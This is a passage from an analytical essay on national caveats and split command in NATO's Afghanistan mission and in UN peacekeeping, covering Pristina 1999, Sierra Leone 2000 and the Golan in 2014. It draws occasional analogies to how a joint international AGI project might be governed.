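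In France, the president made these decisions. Under Jacques Chirac, the regular French battalion stayed in Kabul, which was fairly quiet, even after NATO expanded across the country. But a small French special forces unit fought near the Pakistani border with little publicity. Anyone who judged France by its battalion alone would have called it timid, despite the special forces' fighting. The article leaves special forces out of its ratings because little about them is public.

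Nicolas Sarkozy became president in May 2007 and wanted more influence in NATO. France then sent training teams outside Kabul, and in 2008 it placed a battalion under American command in Kapisa, a more dangerous area near the capital. Under Sarkozy's looser rules, French advisers could follow their Afghan battalion to other regions, but they still had to phone Paris first. Several Canadian officers said that after a large prison break in the summer of 2008, one team and its Afghans arrived about 24 hours late because they were waiting for permission.

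### Testing the claim on the article's own table

The article lists 16 countries with at least 500 troops in Afghanistan at the end of 2009. It classes eight as having coalition governments: Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Turkey. The other eight are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Poland, Romania, Spain and the United States. Saideman and Auerswald conclude that coalition governments tend to impose restrictive caveats, but they report no statistical test.

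The calculation below is not from the paper, but it uses the paper's ratings. It applies Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. The test gives the probability of a gap at least this large, in the direction the theory predicts, if caveats were unrelated to the type of government. Researchers often want this probability to be below 0.05 before they put much trust in a pattern.

| Caveats counted as restrictive | Coalition governments | Other governments | Chance of a gap this large |
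|---|---|---|---|
| Tight only | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0.30 |
| Tight only, with Romania as medium | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0.14 |
| Tight or medium, with Canada and France by their later rating | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0.06 |
| Tight or medium, with Canada and France by their earlier rating | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 0.28 |

Romania appears twice because the rating of its caveats changed from tight in the article to medium in the 2014 book.

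Another difficulty is that, according to the article's own notes, Turkey had a coalition government only until 2002, before NATO took over ISAF, while Australia had one until 2007. If the two countries swap places, tight caveats are equally common in both groups, at 3 of 8 each. Including medium caveats and using the later ratings for Canada and France still gives 7 of 8 against 3 of 8.

The pattern leans in the predicted direction, but how strongly depends on choices a sceptic could make differently. With only 16 countries, a real effect of moderate size could easily miss the usual threshold for statistical significance, so these results do not refute the theory. But they make it unwise to predict any one country's behaviour from its type of government. Denmark had a coalition and fought with few restrictions in one of the most dangerous parts of Helmand, while Spain had a single-party government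 and tight caveats.

### Rival explanations

Saideman and Auerswald reject three other explanations. A greater threat of terrorism should have led to looser caveats, but Spain, where an attack linked to al-Qaeda killed 191 people in 2004, had tighter caveats than Poland, which had suffered no such attack. Public opinion also explains little. Average support for the war was similar in Poland (21 per cent) and Turkey (18 per cent), yet Turkish caveats were tight and Polish ones loose. Support was slightly lower in Britain than in Germany, yet Britain restricted its troops far less. National military culture might explain German caution, but it changes too slowly to explain why Canada and France changed their rules within a few years.

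Patrick Mello, in *National restrictions in multinational military operations* (2019), distinguishes three kinds of restriction. Structural restrictions, such as a constitutional ban on fighting without a UN mandate, apply regardless of what politicians want at the time. Procedural restrictions, above all a parliament's right to vote on deployments, stop a government only if enough members object. Operational restrictions are the caveats, and they may result from either of the other two. In NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo, for example, Germany sent aircraft that attacked Serbian air defences but did not join the bombing of other targets. Mello treats this as an operational restriction that resulted from a structural one.

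His scheme suggests that coalition government may be a proxy for a parliament's power to veto deployments in advance. Germany, Denmark and Sweden all had both. NATO's secretary general, Jaap de Hoop Scheffer, who had spent 16 years in the Dutch parliament, blamed parliaments when he discussed caveats in 2004. The 2012 table cannot separate the two causes, but Denmark counts against both explanations because it imposed few caveats.

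Per Marius Frost-Nielsen compared Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway in NATO's 2011 air campaign in Libya. He tested three explanations for caveats: bargaining at home, concern for the alliance, and leaders' fear of risk. Each fit at least one country. In Mello's summary, domestic politics helped explain whether a government imposed caveats, and pressure from allies explained which kind it chose. This is compatible with Saideman and Auerswald's theory, but their theory largely leaves out the influence of allies.

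Ray's doctoral dissertation, *(Somewhat) Willing & Able* (2020), traces caveats to how sensitive a country is to casualties and how much weight it gives to protecting civilians. A coalition government might well form in a country that already has these concerns, in which case the coalition would reflect them rather than cause the caveats.

Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. Gunnar Fermann and Frost-Nielsen argue in *Conceptualizing caveats for political research* (2018) that scholars' findings are hard to compare because they have no agreed definition of a caveat. They propose measuring direct restrictions on force against the coalition's common rules of engagement, and tracking indirect ones through the tasks a contingent accepts and the places it may go. Researchers using these measures would be more likely to agree about Romania. The disagreement is not yet settled. A project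 at the Swedish Defence University, *Varying commitments*, compares NATO's force in Bosnia with the African Union's in Somalia to find out why contingents in the same mission differ.

### Why obedience is a misleading measure

Commanders learned not to give orders that a contingent would refuse, so a count of refused orders would overstate an ISAF commander's power. Since at least the Bosnian missions of the 1990s, NATO commanders have kept spreadsheets of each contingent's declared caveats and planned around them. An early NATO plan for Afghanistan was broad enough to let countries opt in or out of particular missions and rules.

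A record of orders can greatly overstate how useful a contingent was to its commander. In an invented example, a commander has 100 tasks for a contingent and knows that its government would forbid 40 of them. He orders the other 60, and the contingent carries out 57. An observer who sees only the orders would find that the contingent obeyed 95 per cent of the time, although it did only 57 per cent of what the commander needed. The real gap is unknown because nobody records the requests that a commander decides not to make.

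German officials unintentionally gave an example of this in 2009, when they told Saideman and Auerswald that NATO commanders had never asked German troops to help allies outside their area, and that the minister could have agreed to such a request. Officials from allied countries disputed this. If the Germans were right, they had refused no requests only because commanders had not asked. Grant's statement that he never had to reject a NATO request because of Canadian rules is similarly ambiguous. His rules were loose, but NATO also knew what they were and may have avoided making requests they ruled out.

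Governments filter requests even before their troops leave home, and a contingent chosen this way will seldom need to refuse much once it arrives. In October 2002 Germany, preparing to help lead ISAF, asked Norway for its Telemark Battalion, or at least one company of it. Norway offered seven staff officers and a team of 14 to 16 people to liaise with civilians, according to the Norwegian government's *Norway's military effort*. The official inquiry found that Norway remained mostly free to choose which "building blocks" it supplied.

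Fermann's book *Coping with Caveats in Coalition Warfare* describes the uncertainty that remains for a force commander, who has difficulty using national contingents "in meaningful ways" when there are two chains of command and only partly shared commitments. Declared caveats reduce this uncertainty because a commander can plan around a known ban. NATO's parliamentary assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, therefore focused on undeclared caveats in its November 2005 resolution on the subject.

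A joint AGI project would probably produce the same kind of misleading record. If the director learned that one government would never let its engineers work on military uses, that work would go to others, and years could pass without an open refusal. The lack of refusals would be little evidence of whose orders the engineers would follow if their government and the director disagreed.

### When governments relaxed the rules

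Governments could loosen their caveats in an emergency, however. At a summit in Riga in November 2006, nine months after the Meymana riot, governments with caveats agreed that ISAF could use their troops anywhere in Afghanistan *in extremis* (in an extreme emergency). It was unclear what counted as an emergency, so a commander could not include these troops in a plan and could at best hope that they would come once something had gone badly wrong.

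NATO had little power to demand more of its members. It decides by consensus and depends on voluntary contributions, and Auerswald and Saideman argue that if members had to join every operation, they would vote against most missions. On this view, NATO has to accept some caveats to have a large force at all. Some allies suffered heavier losses than others. By the end of 2009, Canada had lost 138 soldiers killed in action, with about 2,800 troops in Afghanistan, while Germany had lost 29, with more than 4,200 troops there. This was partly because Kandahar, where the Canadians served, was more dangerous than the north, but caveats helped to keep German troops in the north.

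Some governments did relax their rules. German troops went into the western region to support Norwegians based near the boundary between the two commands. French training teams went to Kandahar for a time after consulting Paris, as usual. US Embassy Oslo's *Norway, ISAF and the Faryab PRT* (2006), a leaked cable, reports that a Norwegian defence official told American diplomats in May 2006 that Norway would lift caveats on its own ISAF troops. They also discussed the lessons of Meymana. Norway planned to move the camp to a safer place and send more soldiers, so it was not relying on its allies to change their caveats.

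In each of these cases the force commander still had to wait for a capital to agree.

Colonel Roger Housen, who led Belgium's contingent from October 2003 to March 2004, broke his country's caveats. He also worked in ISAF's operations centre, where his job was to collect heavy weapons from Afghan factions, which took him to the dangerous Panjshir Valley. The caveats restricted Belgian troops to ISAF headquarters and Kabul airport, no other country would provide an escort, and the defence minister in Brussels refused to make an exception. Housen took Belgian soldiers to the valley anyway. The authorities at home had no procedure for checking what he did and would have found out only if somebody had died.

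His case shows that an officer's loyalty to the mission can sometimes outweigh an explicit instruction from home, at least when nobody at home is checking. It is hard to say how often this happened, because officers who got away with it had good reason to keep quiet.

### Gaza and Ukraine

Governments set similar limits when they discussed new forces in 2025 and 2026. In October 2025 King Abdullah of Jordan told the BBC that countries might help keep the peace in Gaza and train Palestinian police, but that nobody would want to enforce peace there. In November the Security Council authorised a stabilisation force whose tasks included helping disarm armed groups, which is close to the enforcement the king had said nobody would want to do.

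The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, who led a coalition, said in January 2026 that Germany might contribute troops to a force for Ukraine after a ceasefire and base them in a neighbouring NATO country. The Bundestag would have to decide. His proposal limited where the troops would be based, much like the caveat that had kept German soldiers in northern Afghanistan. Both leaders spoke before either force had deployed, so their remarks are better evidence of what governments wanted to avoid than of the caveats a force commander would later receive.

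## Orders from home in UN peacekeeping

UN force commanders have often had less warning of caveats than NATO commanders in Afghanistan, who could plan around the ones governments had declared. This is because the UN Secretariat maintained for years that peacekeeping did not allow caveats. Governments imposed them anyway, and force commanders found out when a mission got into trouble. In an essay in the Center on International Cooperation's *Global Peace Operations Review Annual Compilation 2016* (2017), the peacekeeping scholar Alexandra Novosseloff wrote that contingents refusing orders, or waiting for their capitals to confirm or countermand them, had become "the norm rather than the exception".

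That is a strong claim, and she gives no count. The best evidence on it comes from the UN's own inspectors.

### Eight missions and 507 incidents

The Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) audits and evaluates the UN's work, and it can publish findings that the departments concerned dislike. Its *Evaluation of the implementation and results of protection of civilians mandates* (2014) covered eight of the nine missions that the Security Council had told to protect civilians, leaving out the one in Mali because it was too new. All of these missions had legal authority to use force, including deadly force, as a last resort against people attacking civilians.

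The evaluators held 170 interviews with UN staff in New York and in the field, diplomats from contributing countries and all five permanent members of the Security Council, host-government officials, and civil society groups. They also reviewed the Secretary-General's reports to the Council from 2010 to 2013, which describe 507 incidents involving civilians. Missions reported an immediate response to 101 of them, or 20 per cent. OIOS counted a response as immediate if the mission intervened, politically or militarily, during the attack.

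The rate was 68 per cent in Abyei, a small territory that Sudan and South Sudan both claim, 26 per cent in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and under 10 per cent in Haiti and South Sudan. The ten deadliest attacks killed more than 2,200 people in total, and no mission reported responding to any of them while it was under way. Afterwards the missions sent patrols, flew out the wounded and brought local leaders together to talk.

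Even peacekeepers on the spot almost never used force. Only four missions told OIOS that they had ever fired warning shots, and only three that they had fired to kill. Shows of force were also rare, although they could work. In December 2011, about 8,000 armed young men who had just destroyed the town of Likuangole in South Sudan advanced on neighbouring Pibor. The UN mission moved armoured personnel carriers into position beside the South Sudanese army, and the attackers withdrew. UN troops had also been at Likuangole but did not use force there.

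### Why 20 per cent is not a rate of obedience

These findings do not measure disobedience, mainly because the evaluators did not record whether anyone had ordered troops to intervene. In most of the 507 incidents, no peacekeepers were present at any point during the attack. The Secretary-General's reports may also leave out some responses, because they are written to brief the Council on a whole country, not to log each patrol.

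OIOS lists several other reasons for inaction, any of which could keep even an obedient battalion in camp. Missions believed they had too little firepower and too few aircraft and soldiers for the area they had to cover. In the Congo, the UN had scattered its troops among small bases near known trouble spots, and its officers came to believe this had "salami sliced" the force into units too small to act.

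Soldiers also feared punishment. In a confidential 2013 UN survey, they mentioned courts martial, repatriation, lost pay and prosecution at the International Criminal Court as possible consequences of using too much force. One interviewee told the evaluators that there were penalties for action but none for inaction.

Many peacekeepers understood that the host government, whose consent a mission needs, had the first duty to protect its people, but fewer understood that the duty passed to them if it failed. When the M23 rebels took the Congolese city of Goma in November 2012, UN leaders argued that their troops could fight only in support of the Congolese army, which had fled. The mission's general mandate to protect civilians did not contain that condition. Contributing governments also disagreed about what counts as an "imminent threat", which often determines whether peacekeepers may shoot.

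In one mission, the leaders all opposed any use of force, so a contingent could have done everything its force commander wanted and still never have used force.

### The second line of command

OIOS's evidence on orders from home came from interviews. People at every level, in New York and in the missions, said that some contributing governments had imposed written or unwritten caveats that in effect ruled out force. Interviewees also said that unit commanders routinely reported orders to their capitals, asked for advice, and followed it even if it contradicted the force commander or the brigade commander. OIOS called this practice a "de facto dual line of command". UN rules forbid troops to act on national instructions.

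Several commanders confirmed the practice of taking orders from home, including some from a country that other interviewees had named. They were admitting to breaking a rule and had little to gain from it. Complaints by UN officials about foreign battalions would be weak evidence on their own, since each side in a failed mission has reason to blame the other.

It is reasonable to believe that calling home was widespread, but the interviews do not show how often a call changed what a unit did, or how many of the 406 incidents without an immediate response the practice explains. OIOS did not name the governments involved or count the calls. Some ministries presumably told their officers to go ahead, and interviewees would be less likely to remember those occasions than the ones when a battalion failed to turn up.

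The evaluators knew of no case in which a mission had told the Security Council that a unit had failed to carry out the force commander's order. Missions did not mention such failures even in their routine situation reports to New York. Officers reportedly preferred to keep "harmonious relations" with contingents whose help they would need again.

### The department objects

The UN's departments of peacekeeping and field support replied in a memorandum that OIOS published with the evaluation. They thought it unfair to judge protection by the use of force, which everyone hopes will be rare. They also objected that the evaluation's definition of force was so narrow that it excluded escorting civilians to safety or securing an area. Both complaints are fair as criticisms of the overall picture of UN peacekeeping, but they have little bearing on who gives the orders.

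The departments wrote that challenges to command and control were "exceedingly rare" and that officials dealt with them promptly by talking to the governments concerned. The basis for this claim is unclear. If missions left refusals out of their reports, officials in New York would have seen few of them, however many there were. OIOS had no count of its own to check the claim against.

The dispute changed one recommendation. In its draft, OIOS had asked UN headquarters to take up each refusal with the government concerned and regularly tell the Security Council how the cases ended. The departments doubted that the Council was the right place to discuss a particular unit's performance. In the published version, missions must still report refusals to headquarters, but the Secretary-General only "may consider" informing the Council, and only of serious or systemic cases. The departments accepted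 the recommendations, with a comment on this one.

In 2017, OIOS reviewed what the departments had done about its recommendations. Its *Inspection of the performance of missions’ operational responses to Protection of Civilians* (2018) covered four of the five largest missions with mandates to protect civilians, from March 2014 to July 2017. According to the inspection's summary, a central issue in both the original evaluation and the 2017 review was the risk that missions would underperform or fail to respond.

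At first sight its results look much better. Missions reported responding to 62 per cent of incidents, according to the International Peace Institute (2020), a think tank in New York that studied the UN's methods for holding peacekeepers to account. But 64 per cent of those responses came after the incident was over, and only 12 per cent came before it began. If each incident drew at most one response, the share that drew one before or during the violence was

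0.62 × (1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.22,

or 22 per cent. The two studies covered different missions and used different definitions, so this is a rough comparison. Still, 22 per cent is so close to the earlier 20 per cent that most of the apparent improvement probably comes from counting help that arrived late.

The inspection also found that missions were more likely to respond if they had known in advance where the threat was, and that the response rate varied with the number of civilians killed. A mission's capability and its distance from the incident made little or no difference. This makes unwillingness a more likely main cause of inaction than a lack of helicopters and soldiers, but it does not show who was unwilling. It might have been a ministry in a distant capital, the colonel, or the head of the mission.

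Two cases give a closer view, because in both of them the people involved quarrelled in public.

### The Golan Heights, August 2014

The UN has kept a small force between Israel and Syria on the Golan Heights since 1974, and for most of that time it was a quiet posting. On 28 August 2014, fighters of the Nusra Front, al-Qaeda's branch in Syria, captured 45 Fijian peacekeepers. They also surrounded about 70 Filipinos at two other posts and demanded their weapons.

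The force commander, Lieutenant General Iqbal Singh Singha of India, now had hostages to recover. According to General Gregorio Catapang, the head of the Philippine armed forces, Singha wanted the Filipinos to give up their arms so that the fighters would not harm the Fijians. The Filipinos consulted Manila, and Catapang told them not to comply, because Philippine regulations forbade surrendering weapons and nobody could promise that the men would be safe without them.

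Other UN troops, including Irish soldiers, evacuated one post on 30 August. The forty men at the other post exchanged fire with the fighters for hours, then slipped out on foot during a truce that night to another UN position about two kilometres away. Catapang was delighted and called for an investigation of Singha.

The UN denied that Singha had ever ordered anyone to hand over weapons. It said he had told the Filipinos to hold their fire and stay where they were while negotiations went on. Singha complained that they had endangered the Fijians by leaving. The Nusra Front released all 45 Fijians unharmed two weeks later, though the Filipinos could not have known that would happen when they left.

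Whether the Filipinos were right depends a good deal on which version is true, but on any version they followed their own capital rather than the force commander. Even on the UN's account, the commander told them to stay, and they asked their capital and left with its approval.

This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Singha was responsible for both the Fijians and the Filipinos, so it could make sense for him to accept more risk for one group to reduce it for the other. Catapang was responsible only for Filipinos. When one country's soldiers are ordered to take a risk for another's, their capital will want to review the order before they carry it out.

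Singha also had very little to threaten the Filipino soldiers with. The heaviest penalty the UN has is sending a unit home, and days before the attack the Philippines had already announced that it would withdraw its Golan contingent in October.

A joint AGI project could avoid arguments about what its director had asked for by recording every instruction in a log that all the member governments can read. That would address only part of this dispute, because a log would not have stopped the Filipinos from calling Manila.

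### Sierra Leone, 2000

On the Golan one contingent disagreed with the command. In Sierra Leone the command disagreed with itself.

The UN sent a force to Sierra Leone in late 1999 to oversee a peace agreement between the government and the Revolutionary United Front, a rebel army that funded itself largely with diamonds. Major General Vijay Jetley of India commanded the force. His deputy was Nigerian, and so was Oluyemi Adeniji, the diplomat who headed the mission. Nigeria had led the West African force that fought the rebels before the UN arrived, and many of its soldiers had moved to UN command. India and Nigeria each supplied about 3,000 troops.

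In May 2000 the rebels took some 500 peacekeepers prisoner. Jetley then wrote a confidential memorandum accusing senior Nigerians, including Adeniji and his own deputy, of working to undermine him and the mission. He alleged that Nigerian officers wanted to stay in control in Sierra Leone because they were profiting from illegal diamond mining, in some cases with the rebels' connivance. The Nigerian government denied all the charges, and Jetley never proved them in public.

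Contingents from several countries had failed to carry out orders from Jetley's headquarters. A UN team that visited in June found a serious lack of cohesion in the mission and no shared understanding of its mandate or of when troops could shoot. Some battalions had arrived without much of the equipment they were supposed to bring. It is often impossible to tell now whether a particular unit refused to obey or was unable to. Jetley had to guess as well, and he had formed a view of the Nigerians that would have made any delay by them look like sabotage.

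The national contingents could still work together. In July Jetley launched an operation to rescue more than 200 peacekeepers, nearly all of them Indian, whom the rebels had surrounded at Kailahun in the east. Nigerian and Ghanaian troops joined the Indians, and the operation succeeded. Jetley had written his memorandum two months earlier, but the Nigerians had not yet read about it in a newspaper.

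The Guardian published the accusations in September. Nigeria wanted Jetley removed, and the mission's leaders could hardly work together. Within a fortnight India announced that it would withdraw its entire contingent. Jordan followed, and a Kenyan general took over the force. India may have had other reasons too, but given the timing, the quarrel very likely played a part.

Jetley, the force commander, was an Indian officer whose largest unit was Indian and whose critics were Nigerian, so the dispute did not fit the usual picture of a neutral commander opposed by a self-interested government. Once the quarrel was public, neither government could easily let its own officer lose. Mixing nationalities at the top had given each country an officer to defend. It had also given each country someone who could report on what the others were doing, as advocates of mixed staffs hope, but in this case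 no one could agree on what those officers had seen.

The mission survived the withdrawal of the Indians and Jordanians. Other countries replaced them, the force grew to more than 17,000, and it finished its work in 2005. Contributors had also pulled out of the UN force in the Congo in 1960–61.

### A brigade that had agreed to fight

In another case, UN troops went on the attack when told to. In March 2013, four months after Goma fell, the Security Council added a Force Intervention Brigade of about 3,000 soldiers to its mission in the Congo. The resolution authorised "targeted offensive operations" against armed groups, whereas other mandates allow only "all necessary means" to protect civilians.

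The troops came from Tanzania, South Africa and Malawi. Governments in the region had been planning a force to fight the M23 before the UN took over the idea, so the three countries knew what they were volunteering for and had already argued about it at home. The mission gave the M23 a public ultimatum to disarm or "face the use of force". By November 2013 the Congolese army had defeated the M23, with the brigade fighting in support.

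OIOS took this as a sign that a clear mandate affects a mission's behavior more than anything else does. The wording surely helped, but the Council had also recruited governments that wanted this fight. A government that did not want it might have refused even a clear order.

The same mission provides a rough test, because brigades from other countries were already in the Congo, under the same force commander and facing the same rebels. After the resolution they deployed in support of the new brigade, but some people in the mission regarded its mandate as "a smaller mandate within a larger mandate", and several contributing governments insisted on keeping the two kinds of peacekeeping apart. The mission's leaders adopted the slogan "One Mandate, One Mission, One Force", but doubts persisted. The new brigade differed mostly in what its governments had agreed to before it arrived, although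 it also had fresh troops and artillery. The Congolese army did much of the fighting, and Rwanda, which had backed the M23, was under pressure from its donors to stop.

Prior agreement also had limits. Tanzania and South Africa had consented in writing to fight armed groups in general, but in practice only to fight the M23. The brigade's mandate covered every armed group in the east, including the FDLR, a militia of Rwandan Hutus with which Tanzania's president had already urged Rwanda to negotiate. In early 2015, the UN withheld its support for an offensive against the FDLR because the Congo had put two generals with poor human rights records in charge. Many diplomats doubted that Tanzania and South Africa had wanted to take part anyway.

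OIOS (2017) found that UN missions in the Congo, Mali and the Central African Republic had some early success against armed groups, but violence returned where there was no credible political process. In January 2025 the M23 took Goma again. That October, the United Nations reported that more than 1,800 civilians and disarmed members of the Congolese forces were sheltering in its bases at the height of the offensive.

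The brigade is still the most useful precedent in UN peacekeeping for a joint AGI project, because its founders got governments to agree to fight before any troops were sent. Members of an AGI project would similarly accept, on joining, that their own engineers may have to halt a training run that their own leaders want to continue. As with the FDLR, a government might later decide that a particular case was not what it had in mind when it agreed.

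### Getting governments to declare their caveats

After the 2014 evaluation, the UN changed its public position. In June 2015, an independent panel on peace operations proposed treating any undeclared national restriction as disobedience of a lawful command. That September, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon asked governments to disclose their caveats while negotiating a deployment, so that the Secretariat could decide whether to take the troops. The Secretariat would accept no new caveats afterwards.

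He also instructed every mission to report any contingent that refused an order. The Secretariat would then inform the contingent's government and the Security Council, and would send the unit home if nothing improved. This was tougher than the recommendation that the peacekeeping department had helped to weaken the year before.

In March 2016 the Special Committee on Peacekeeping Operations, the contributing governments' main forum at the UN, endorsed the call to declare caveats before deployment, but not any penalty for governments that added new ones later.

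In her essay for the Center on International Cooperation, Novosseloff explains that a government might not declare its caveats because the UN pays for troops, and a government that admits to awkward restrictions may lose its place to one that does not. The paperwork makes it easy to stay silent, because a government signs a memorandum of understanding with the UN, but its unit's tasks are set out in a separate document that nobody signs. Even a declared caveat may be left out of the mission's operational plan, so the force commander may learn of it only in a crisis.

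She would rather have the UN manage caveats than condemn them, because a parliament that limits the risks its soldiers run is doing its job. She proposes writing each caveat into the operational plan and sending the plan to every capital for approval, roughly as NATO does. She recognises that this would be slow with over 120 contributing countries. It would at least distinguish a restriction that everyone knew about from a colonel's decision on the day to stay in camp and find an excuse later.

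Undeclared caveats persisted. Chen (2025), in *Managing Peace Operations*, reports that in several cases the UN learned of one only after the unit had deployed. He also describes how the UN's payments discourage activity. The UN reimburses governments every month for working equipment, and stops paying for a vehicle that breaks down or is blown up. A contingent therefore does best financially by bringing many vehicles and leaving them parked. The General Assembly created a bonus for units that perform well in dangerous conditions, but missions have not asked for it in several years. Chen suspects that force commanders don't know it exists.

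*The Accountability System for the Protection of Civilians in UN Peacekeeping* (Di Razza, 2020) describes the UN's sanctions for poor performance as inconsistent, opaque and highly politicised. In February 2016 gunmen attacked a camp for displaced people at a UN base in Malakal, South Sudan. A UN inquiry recommended "decisive action" against contingents that failed, including sending whole units home, according to a case study by the International Peace Institute (2020). Punishing failure also risks losing troops. Later that year Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon dismissed the Kenyan general who commanded the force in South Sudan after it failed to protect civilians in the capital, Juba. Kenya took this as an insult and announced the withdrawal of about 1,000 troops. It relented some months later, under a new Secretary-General.

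By 2025 the UN was asking for more than it had ten years earlier. Its October report said that all units must deploy without any caveats, and that missions were monitoring and reporting undeclared ones to resolve them within a set time. Officials from three departments now meet every month to discuss serious underperformance. UN Peacekeeping's *7th A4P+ Progress Report* (2025) describes improvement plans for weak units, with repatriation to be considered "where needed". The drawback of asking for no caveats at all is that a government that has one, as most probably do, gets less credit for declaring it than it would have under Ban's policy, when doing so at least started a negotiation.

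The United Nations' *Report of the Special Committee on Peacekeeping Operations* (2026), adopted in March, calls for repercussions when contingents underperform, including when personnel are withdrawn or relocated without authorisation. It suggests keeping records that would count against people in future deployments, particularly for senior posts. Ten years earlier the committee would not back any penalty for a new caveat, so it too has changed its position, at least on paper.

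It would also give the UN a little leverage over any colonel who hopes to command a UN force, though his promotion at home would still depend on the ministry.

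## How multinational commands have split in crises

In nine crises between 1960 and 2016, at least one contingent in a joint military force did not do what the force needed. Most often it refused an order or stayed where it was. Two of the crises appear twice in the table because their contingents behaved differently from one another.

| What a contingent did | Crises | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, or did not act | Somalia 1993, Pristina 1999, Sierra Leone 2000, Kosovo 2004, Meymana 2006, Golan Heights 2014 | 6 of 9 |
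| Left, or announced that it would | Congo 1960–61, Sierra Leone 2000, South Sudan 2016 | 3 of 9 |
| Took a position for its own government | Cyprus 1963, Pristina 1999 | 2 of 9 |

Newspapers and histories covered these cases, but many refusals go unreported, so the proportions are only a rough guide. Seizure probably occurs in far fewer than two in nine of all disagreements between contingents and commanders.

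### Pristina airfield, June 1999

On 3 June 1999 Yugoslavia's president, Slobodan Milosevic, accepted terms for ending NATO's air war over Kosovo. Russia had helped negotiate the terms but found it politically very hard to endorse NATO's leading role in the force that would follow. In *Strobe Talbott*, a PBS Frontline interview, the chief American negotiator recalls that the parties therefore put NATO's role in a footnote. They had not settled who would command Russian troops in Kosovo, or whether Russia would have its own sector.

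Russia already had a brigade in the NATO-led force in Bosnia. Formally, the brigade answered to General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, through a Russian deputy at his headquarters. According to RFE/RL, 200 to 300 of its soldiers now set off for the airfield outside Pristina, Kosovo's capital, where NATO had planned to put its own headquarters.

*Pristina* (Gareth, 2026) follows the next three days almost hour by hour. It relies heavily on the memoir of Mike Jackson, the British general who commanded KFOR, the NATO-led Kosovo force, so it shows Clark mostly as Jackson saw him.

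At about 10:35 on Friday 11 June, Jackson was at his headquarters outside Skopje in Macedonia with his immediate superior, the American admiral James Ellis. They saw on CNN a Russian column with "KFOR" painted on its vehicles, although KFOR had no Russian contingent. Clark telephoned and told Jackson to secure the airfield before the Russians reached it.

Jackson's troops were not due to cross the border until the next day. *Gen. Strangelove and the Wimps* (Fox, 1999) reports that NATO had already delayed the move by 24 hours because several contingents, particularly the American one, were not ready. Going early would break the agreement with the Serbs, who had prepared the bridges and tunnels on the road north for demolition. British and French paratroops could fly in, but if the Serbs blew up the road, the paratroops might wait days or weeks for relief.

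By 11:45 the Russians were expected to arrive at 15:00, according to intelligence reports. Jackson and Ellis hurried to Skopje airport, where the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, happened to be passing through. She called the Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, who denied that anything unusual was happening.

Jackson got back at about 13:00 and found that NATO's air operations centre in Italy would not provide air cover without a direct order from Ellis. A Russian news agency then reported that six transport aircraft had left Moscow with a thousand airborne soldiers, although later intelligence showed no sign of them. Clark's written order to occupy the airfield arrived minutes after that report.

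Jackson rang Clark's deputy, the British general Rupert Smith, who pointed out that an assault would fall outside KFOR's UN mandate, so each contingent could consult its capital and decline to take part. The French did so ten minutes later. The Americans offered six Apache attack helicopters but no ground troops. That left the British paratroops, whom FlightGlobal described as on standby to fly in with a force of Gurkhas. Jackson decided he would resign rather than send them alone.

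He did not have to. Clark said in a conference call that Yeltsin had promised President Clinton that the Russians would withdraw, and Smith later told Jackson to stand the paratroops down. American records leave some doubt about that promise. In the Clinton Presidential Library's *Draft Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1999), Vice President Al Gore complains to Russia's prime minister, Sergei Stepashin, about broken assurances, but names only Ivanov as having given any.

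By the time KFOR crossed the border at 05:00 on Saturday, the Russians held the airfield. British scouts arrived to find them dug in and pointing guns. One of the scouts, Captain James Blunt, has said that Clark ordered them over the radio to overpower the Russians. The officers queried the order twice and agreed among themselves to refuse it and risk a court martial if it came again. Then Jackson told them to hold their position. This is one man's memory of orders heard over a poor radio link, but it suggests that the officers on the ground might have refused the order even if every general had passed it on.

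That evening Jackson flew to the airfield and shared a flask of whisky with the Russian commander, General Viktor Zavarzin, in the wrecked terminal. Adrian Freer, the British brigadier there, recalled in Prishtina Insight's *British Brigadier Recalls ‘World War Three’ Moment in Kosovo* that he stayed overnight and ate Russian rations. The Independent reported that Jackson admitted the Russians were outside his command.

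While Jackson was away, Clark rang Jackson's chief of staff, Andrew Ridgway, and told him to block the runway with helicopters. The commander of the American contingent refused to supply any, because he too thought the task fell outside the mandate. He then reluctantly changed his mind, and Ridgway suspected that Clark had spoken to him. By then the weather was too bad to fly.

American diplomats had more success. On Saturday afternoon and evening they persuaded Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria to close their airspace to Russian military flights, so Moscow could not reinforce its soldiers by air.

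Clark arrived in Skopje just before 09:00 on Sunday and again ordered an operation to take the runway. Jackson asked on whose authority. Clark said his own, and added that NATO's secretary general, Javier Solana, had told him that morning to do whatever he thought best. Jackson made his remark about not starting a third world war and rang Charles Guthrie, Britain's chief of defence. Guthrie told Clark that both he and General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the American joint chiefs of staff, agreed with Jackson. Clark then rang Shelton, who said Washington liked the idea of blocking the runways, but not if it meant a confrontation with the Russians.

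Clark gave Jackson a formal order anyway and asked whether he understood that refusing it meant giving up his post. Jackson agreed to pass the order on. It now called for armoured vehicles, and the only armoured unit in Kosovo that could carry it out was British. The order reached the British general Richard Dannatt, who rang the Ministry of Defence in London, and the ministry refused permission. Guthrie complained to Shelton, who told Clark to stop. Jackson later wrote that he had not known Dannatt would ring London, but Clark has never believed him.

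The usual story that Jackson simply disobeyed is therefore slightly inaccurate. Fox reached a similar conclusion four months after the event. By his account, Jackson "did not exactly refuse the order" but made clear to Clark that national commanders were playing their red cards. Fox dates the remark about a world war to Friday, while Gareth dates it to Sunday. Fox has probably combined two separate arguments, since both men describe national vetoes on the Friday.

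Fox also explains why the vetoes were legitimate. Jackson had only operational control, and the contributing governments had not approved a mission that included driving Russians off an airfield. He therefore had no authority to order it, and Clark could not give him that authority.

### Who sent the Russians

Everyone agrees that the column went on orders from Moscow, but who gave them is still uncertain. Stepashin told Gore on Saturday that Yeltsin had not ordered the deployment, which "was done through MOD [defence ministry] channels", but a Kremlin official had implied to the press that Yeltsin had approved it. Kaufman (1999), in *Memo and Points for Phone Call with Yeltsin*, suggested to his White House superiors that both accounts might be nearly true. Yeltsin may have ordered preparations in terms that implied permission to go, while leaving himself room to deny it.

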